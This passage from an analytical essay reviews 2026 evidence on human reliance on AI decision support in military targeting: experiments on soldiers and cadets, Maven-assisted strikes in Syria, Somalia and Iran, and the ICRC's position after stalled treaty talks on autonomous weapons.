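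Schwarz's evidence is uneven. The update figure comes from drones, whose makers have to respond to enemy jamming. A program that estimates blast damage may need far fewer changes. Schwarz also points to surging violence and the deaths of children as signs that AI has not delivered the protection its advocates promised. Those deaths have many causes, including decisions about which targets to strike and how much civilian harm to accept, so they don't isolate the effect of a DSS. But they are evidence against the claim that better technology alone will protect civilians.

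### What a reasonable commander may rely on

In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, examines how a DSS affects proportionality. The law judges a commander by what a trained and competent commander would have decided in similar conditions, in good faith and with the information available at the time. Dorsey asks what happens to this standard when a machine supplies much of that information as a number.

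One danger is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. Suppose a DSS predicts three civilian deaths and a drone then shows a market opening next to the target. The commander may take this new evidence into account but adjust too little, raising the estimate to six when someone who had never seen the first figure would have said fifteen. The ICRC's advice to compare outputs with other sources would not fully solve this problem, because the order in which people see the information also matters. A force could ask commanders to make their own estimate before they see the software's.

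Dorsey also fears that commanders who keep following recommendations will lose the skill to judge without them. This is plausible, but the study Dorsey cites for it concerns AI-assisted design, not military command. Dorsey's argument is stronger on existing military practices. The United States and some of its allies have used a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a number of expected civilian deaths below which officers may approve a strike without asking a higher authority. One of Abraham's sources said that Israeli forces could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, with 20 civilian deaths as collateral damage, "even without special permission".

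A cutoff like this can leave legal judgment in place if a general decides the worst cases and a junior officer still has to assess each of the others. Dorsey worries that officers come to treat the number as the answer, and that a DSS makes this easier by producing precise-looking estimates for hundreds of strikes. Dorsey recommends training throughout a system's life and safeguards that keep proportionality a matter of human judgment, but does not call for a ban. Dorsey agrees with the ICRC and explains more exactly how a number can displace the commander's own reasoning.

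The standard may also change as armies adopt these tools. If most competent commanders use software to estimate casualties, a court may accept that a commander was reasonable to rely on it, or may ask why another commander ignored its warning. Under the ICRC's position, both commanders would still have to weigh the estimate against all other reasonably available information and decide for themselves whether the attack would be lawful.

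## 2026: experiments on soldiers, the war on Iran and the ICRC's response

Before 2026, most people who warned about automation bias in targeting relied on evidence from radiologists, air-defence crews and expert workshops. Two studies in 2026 tested soldiers and future officers. Neither found the widespread deference to machines that the ICRC fears, but both left out many of the conditions that make deference likely in war.

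### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

The first study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. Legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky and political scientist Michael Gross, both of the University of Haifa, and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech built a close replica of a real decision support system for targeting and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In the basic comparison, according to the University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants receive intelligence about a target from either an AI or human analysts and assess it.

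Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion and no automation bias. Shereshevsky gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and warns that a single study has clear limits.

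Comparing two sources can show which one people trust more, but not whether they trust either too much. If officers approved 90 per cent of nominations from analysts and 80 per cent from a DSS, when they should approve only half of each, they would show algorithm aversion and still be rubber-stamping both. The result does count against the claim that a machine's recommendation carries special authority with soldiers, which many legal scholars had assumed without testing.

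The effect of explanations is encouraging for the ICRC, which wants users to be able to understand and challenge an output. According to the abstract, as reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's recommendations. But an explanation helps only if it makes people better at separating good nominations from bad ones. If it only makes them approve more, it could let more errors through. Christo's analyst might feel surer of the score of seven after seeing the six phone calls, but still not know how much the calls contributed to it.

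A reader who commented on Schneier's post pointed to another result, that participants approved more strikes if they were men, had conservative politics or felt vengeful towards the adversary. If so, the human judgment that the ICRC wants to protect also varies with factors unrelated to the target.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured something closer to error. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to take a survey, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

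Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant saw ten aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. The images hid some of the features. The participant gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

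They counted switching to a wrong AI answer as automation bias and failing to follow a correct one as algorithm aversion. They based both measures on only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of the rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
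| Predicted chance of switching when the AI was wrong, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to a correct AI answer, as a share of the rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The predicted chances are about twice the raw rates because they cover only rounds with wrong advice. They adjust for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge and views of AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, do not overlap.

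The aversion figures are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they limited the analysis to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but they analysed 516 rounds, nearly as many as one would expect to include AI advice of any kind. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, that total would be about 524. The 516 therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer and the cadet had no reason to switch. If so, 44.4 per cent greatly overstates how often cadets rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have kept an answer because they were confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

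Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as an example of how algorithm aversion can still be deadly. The American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

The finding on automation bias is better supported, though its cause is unclear. Members of the public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. But the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI helps, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The groups also took the test three years apart, one before chatbots became common and the other after.

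Cadets paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. It would be in real life if the description were honest, but in the experiment "extensively tested" advisers were no more likely to be right, so the cadets were trusting the description. An army could exploit the same habit by overselling its software, much as the US Army taught Patriot crews to trust theirs.

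### What a survey cannot reproduce

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. It included time pressure, but not fatigue, a backlog of files, demands from superiors for more targets, or the risk that a mistake would kill someone. The Israeli experiments were closer to real targeting decisions, but they also used simulated strikes. Another commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether the soldiers behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching.

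In the West Point test, the AI was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. The test may therefore understate the bias that a more reliable system would produce. It also could not measure errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the software gave no alert.

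Researchers would get better evidence by giving officers a full shift of target nominations from a system that is right nine times in ten, while a commander presses for more targets. They could then compare how many wrong nominations the officers catch in the first hour and in the eighth.

Command pressure can also cause harm even when the individual reviewer is unbiased. Kahn and colleagues note that an army's procedures might call for staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. They interpret Israel's use of Lavender similarly. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation, they think early reports that users had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use instead reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. That would shift responsibility from the junior officer to whoever set the threshold, and training the junior officer would not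 fix the problem.

### Maven in Syria and Somalia

Evidence from the field includes the pressures that the surveys leave out, but it rarely shows what the AI contributed. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that uses AI to find people and vehicles in drone footage and other data, has the longest record. Google was its first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System shows data from many sources on one screen and helps staff prepare targets.

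*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, describes a strike during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Most US surveillance was aimed at Baghdadi's compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

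If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander wrongly decided that the people inside were hostile. The detection left the commander with minutes or less to make that decision. A more accurate detector could therefore have led to the same deaths. Without Maven, the Americans might have missed the vehicle altogether.

Shabibi looked for a broader pattern in Somalia. The number of strikes that Maven assisted remains classified, so the analysis relies on timing. According to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, Maven reached US special forces at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased when AI was introduced, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it.

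This is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase. Nobody outside the US government can tell which strikes used it. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, which could have raised civilian harm even without new software. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. The analysis is stronger evidence against the promise that AI would make strikes safer, because a large benefit should have been visible. A small one could have been hidden by the other changes, and the models of 2017 were much cruder than today's.

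### Iran and the school in Minab

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Kahn and colleagues, citing Manson's reporting for Bloomberg, write that the system got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days and helped US forces attack thousands of targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the pace at more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds. This figure doesn't measure how long anyone had to review a target, because many teams work at once and militaries prepare some target files long before a war. But staff would have had to recheck old files quickly to know whether they were still accurate.

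One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true even if the officials are right, because software that accurately displays an old record has not malfunctioned. The people who relied on the record may still have failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. An outdated file could also have led to the same strike without AI. To determine whether AI made the difference, investigators would need to know who last checked the file, what the system showed about the file's age, who received the warnings and how long they had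 to act.

Maven reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Minab is the kind of case the ICRC has warned about since 2023. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, though, the evidence for this comes from officials' accounts in the press, and those officials may have reasons to blame the software or one another.

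### Many lawful strikes

Shereshevsky is more worried about scale than about automation bias. The law does not require a force to attack every lawful target, and armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike them all. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that DSS remove much of this restraint. Analysts might find a hundred lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce fifty a day.

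That would be 18,250 a year. If each strike killed two civilians and each commander reasonably judged those deaths proportionate, civilian deaths would rise from 200 to 36,500 a year without any unlawful attack. The figure of two deaths is invented, and a force might not strike every target. But the example shows a gap in the ICRC's approach, because careful human judgment about each attack does not limit the number of attacks.

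Shereshevsky and Shany consider a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that rely on a DSS. The law could presume a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed number, or permit DSS-supported strikes only against high-value targets. States would have to agree on what "high-value" means, and a defender might move more fighters among civilians to push the expected harm above the limit. Officers might also treat any number below the limit as acceptable, which is Dorsey's objection to casualty cutoffs. Such a limit would work better if it were added to the ordinary proportionality assessment than if it replaced it.

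The argument is theoretical, as Shereshevsky says. Armies fighting a bitter urban war might not destroy much less without these systems, since armies using unguided bombs and human planners have also flattened cities.

### The ICRC's position by late 2026

The ICRC kept its basic position in the questions and answers on military AI it published in June 2026, repeating that DSS should support human decisions and referring to its 16 recommendations of 2025. It also warned that the systems can lead to unintended escalation. In October, it published separate questions and answers on DSS in armed conflict.

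In the June text, the ICRC again accepts that a DSS may help protect civilians. It concludes that the effect on civilians depends on how people design and use these systems, which fits the experiments well. However, it wants armed forces to train users about automation bias and does not mention algorithm aversion.

The ICRC also urges the companies behind these systems to assess how armies might use their products, and says it discusses with them how to design systems that reduce civilian harm. Technology firms and their staff are normally civilian, but an enemy may lawfully attack a company's infrastructure if its use in the war makes it a military objective.

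On 12 November, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called on states to ensure that the future of warfare "is not handed over to machines". In a speech to the Security Council on 24 November, she demanded human control over any "weapon, technology or method of war", a phrase broad enough to include DSS. The ICRC suffered a diplomatic defeat between the two statements.

### The failed mandate for a treaty

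The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon, met in Geneva from 16 November to review it. The ICRC wanted them to open negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. It wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest. Its representative Gisel had stressed to Al-Monitor (2026) in August that the ICRC was not asking for a complete ban.

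More than 100 states wanted a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The talks ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November with a much weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that talks will continue until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker text to opposition from both the United States and Russia.

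Negotiators told NPR (*Killer robots*, 2026) that the deal was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still work. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and renewed its call for binding rules.

Even a successful conference would not have regulated DSS directly, because the ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous if a human makes the decision. A treaty might still have affected DSS, because negotiators would have had to settle how much human involvement would exempt a weapon. If a quick click were enough, a force could avoid a ban on autonomous attacks against people by having an operator approve every target. If the treaty required a real assessment, that standard could later have spread to target nominations. States have now put off that question, and the ICRC's recommendations on DSS remain voluntary.

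The non-binding *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* does cover DSS. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, as Kahn and colleagues note. It says states should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. That provision does not mention algorithm aversion, which both 2026 studies reported.

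Armed forces usually reply that a person already decides. The United States has national policies on human oversight of the use of force. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* describes the Israeli military's principle that "only a military commander can make the final decision" to use force, with or without AI. It also acknowledges that automation bias and opacity are challenges. Neither reply sets a minimum time for each review or limits how many nominations one officer may handle.
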